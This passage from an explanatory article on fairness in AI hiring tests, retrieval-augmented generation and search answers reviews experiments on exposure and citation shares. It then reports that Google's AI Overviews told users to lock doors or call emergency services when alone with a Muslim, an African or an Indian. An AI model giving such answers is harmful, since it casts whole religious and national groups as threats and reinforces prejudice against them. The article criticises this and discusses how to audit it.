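Extracting job-related facts before scoring probably removed many of the cues, so a system that reads whole CVs could behave differently. Most versions also changed several cues at once, so a bonus for one cue could cancel a penalty for another. One version gave the candidate a woman's North African name, a long commute, fluency in Arabic and a disability. Yashwant and colleagues present the figures as a worked example and make no claim about any deployed system.

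Even a perfect version of this test would cover only part of counterfactual fairness, because it leaves the candidate's schooling and work history unchanged.

### Choosing what the model reads

In RAG, the software passes only a few documents to the model, so retrieval works like a shortlist, and selection rates and true positive rates can be measured on the documents that are passed on. Exposure is harder to define, because position bias describes people who stop reading partway down a page, while a model takes in all the passages at once. The model may still favour some positions, but its attention need not follow the DCG curve. The reader eventually sees the people and sources named in the answer, so their groups' shares need checking too.

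In 2025, Kim and Diaz proposed applying the expected exposure principle of Diaz and colleagues to RAG. Their retrieval step ranks documents randomly, with more relevant documents more likely to rank higher, and a setting controls the amount of randomness.

In May 2026, Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, compared a version of this method with three others. The collection held 4,800 Wikipedia biographies of people from 48 fields, half of them women. Prompts asked for role models or influential people in a field. The software retrieved 50 candidates, passed the opening 100 words of five biographies to GPT-4o mini, and told it to name only people from those five. Each method had 80 trials:

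| How the five biographies were chosen | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of people cited | Answers' "utility" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance score | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random, weighted by relevance | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| About half from each sex | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random, corrected towards equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Sorting by relevance gave women an eighth of the exposure, although they made up half of the collection. Weighted random draws didn't help, because they preserve any skew in the relevance scores. Kim and Diaz's method is fair if those scores are right. Tikoo instead assumes that the scores are biased, which the experiment doesn't test, and aims for an even split, in line with the "we're all equal" view.

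Choosing about half from each sex gave women only 29% of the exposure because the women usually came last. If three men take the first three places and two women take the rest, the DCG curve gives the women 28%. But women made up 35% of the people cited, which is closer to their 40% share of such a list. This suggests that lower positions influenced the model more than they would influence a person. If so, a site that balances exposure at the retrieval stage is balancing a quantity that only partly affects what the model cites. Under the last method's correction, women had 52% of the exposure but 63% of the citations, which overshot the target.

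Tikoo concludes that bias in RAG comes mainly from retrieval. The table supports this, since citations rise and fall with exposure. However, the experiment used only one language model and one kind of question.

It is less clear how much fairness worsens the answers. "Utility" here measures how many of the people named in an answer the model correctly linked to a retrieved biography. Tikoo attributes the drop to 61% to less relevant biographies moving up the list, which is plausible, but utility doesn't measure whether the people named were influential. The method that picked about half from each sex lost no utility, so an operator could start with that method and vary who comes first.

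### When the answer replaces the list

Google displays AI Overviews, its short written answers, above the links. Users can scroll past an overview but can't turn the feature off, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. In a ranked list, better pages can offset a bad one in third place. A written answer has no ranks to spread exposure across, and a reader sees only one version of it.

Some fairness definitions still apply. An operator can count, over many searches, how often answers mention each group. The operator can also require similar questions to get similar answers, which is individual fairness applied to questions instead of people. If two questions differ only in the group they name, and the group doesn't matter to the answer, the answers should be the same.

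In August 2026, people found that Google's overviews were failing this last test. Bhaskar Mitra, a search researcher who co-wrote the paper on expected exposure, saw an Instagram post about the query "am alone with a muslim" and got the same harmful response when he tried it. Mitra (2026) reports in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* that the same query with "christian" or "hindu" didn't seem to produce it. According to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, the overview told users to leave the area or call 911 if they felt unsafe or faced an emergency. For a similar query about an Israeli, it described the person as "an individual, just like anyone else".

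The query mentions only a person's religion and gives no sign of danger, yet the answer describes that person as a threat. This is a very direct form of representational harm.

Google's AI treated other groups similarly. When Tangermann and Christian (2026) searched for "I'm alone with an African" for *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, it advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services. They found similar warnings for several nationalities, including Indians. Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, reports that the advice for a Brit was to offer tea and remark on the weather. A week later, Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) covered a test by the German broadcaster DW that reportedly also found different responses for Indians and other nationalities.

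Mitra is cautious about drawing conclusions from his own searches. Other people reported harmful responses for other religions and identities. Results almost certainly vary by place, time and user, and Google may also be sampling from several possible answers instead of always showing the most likely one.

These caveats matter for the comparison between religions. If the warning appeared in 30% of searches regardless of religion, someone who searched once for each of the three would still see it for Muslims but not for Christians or Hindus about 15% of the time. Distinguishing a 30% warning rate from a 10% rate takes about 60 searches per group, all from the same place and at about the same time. None of the published tests seems to have done this.

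Google wrote on X that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It added that results can vary a lot between searches and that the inconsistent warnings weren't unique to any one group. Drecksler reports that Google also told Futurism, the site that published Tangermann and Christian's tests, that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. Results for queries about nationalities then became neutral, but a query about a person from Virginia Beach still brought up the warning.

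The Virginia Beach result supports Google's explanation, since few people stereotype that city's residents as dangerous. But the query about a Brit also contained "alone" and got a joke about tea. Either that difference was due to chance or the flag depended on more than one word, and only Google can easily find out which.

Equal warning rates wouldn't make the warnings acceptable, though. A system that told every user to fear every group would satisfy demographic parity. The harm would also be unequal, because a warning about Muslims, unlike one about people from Virginia Beach, confirms a prejudice that many readers already hold.

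Google's revised answer, as quoted by Islam Channel, describes being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal, safe, and no different than being alone with anyone else". That is far better, but "safe" goes too far, because a stranger's religion doesn't indicate whether they are harmless or dangerous. A more accurate answer would say that, and give the emergency number for anyone who is frightened by the person they are with.

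Operators may find it harder to blame the web for such answers than for a bad link. According to Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026), two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Jacy Anthis, Kristian Lum and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that a general-purpose language model can't be fair in any of the established technical senses, because each definition either doesn't extend logically to such a model or is infeasible in practice.

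Removing group labels can't keep information about identity out of a language model, because the training text is full of names, dialects and other clues, and many tasks need those clues. Group fairness requires a population, a set of groups and an outcome that someone can check, but a model that writes poems, contracts and medical advice has no single outcome. Definitions of fairness to the people who supply content assume that the system presents separate items, but a written answer can blend the work of many authors without naming any of them. Testing every use for every group isn't realistic, and a model that passes in one setting may fail in another.

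Small groups make the practical problem worse. If 5% of people have one trait and 5% have another, and the two are unrelated, only 0.25% have both. An auditor who needs 400 people with both traits to estimate an error rate reasonably precisely would have to sample 160,000. The auditor would need a sample like that for every use of the model, along with agreement on what counts as an error.

The argument is strongest against the claim that a model is fair in general. "Impossible" is too strong for the practical part, because multicalibration can cover millions of overlapping groups when there is one outcome to predict. The logical part is also weaker once the task is specified. If an employer uses a language model to rank applicants for one job, there is a known pool of people, a ranked list, and eventually a record of who was suitable, so every fairness definition for rankings applies, whatever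 else the model can do. Anthis and colleagues also recommend evaluating models in particular contexts.

The same approach works for some written answers. An auditor can take a narrow question such as "I'm alone with a ...", fill in one group after another, repeat each search and count the warnings. But the results would apply only to that question, so a model that passed could still describe the same groups unfairly when someone asks whom to hire or where to live.
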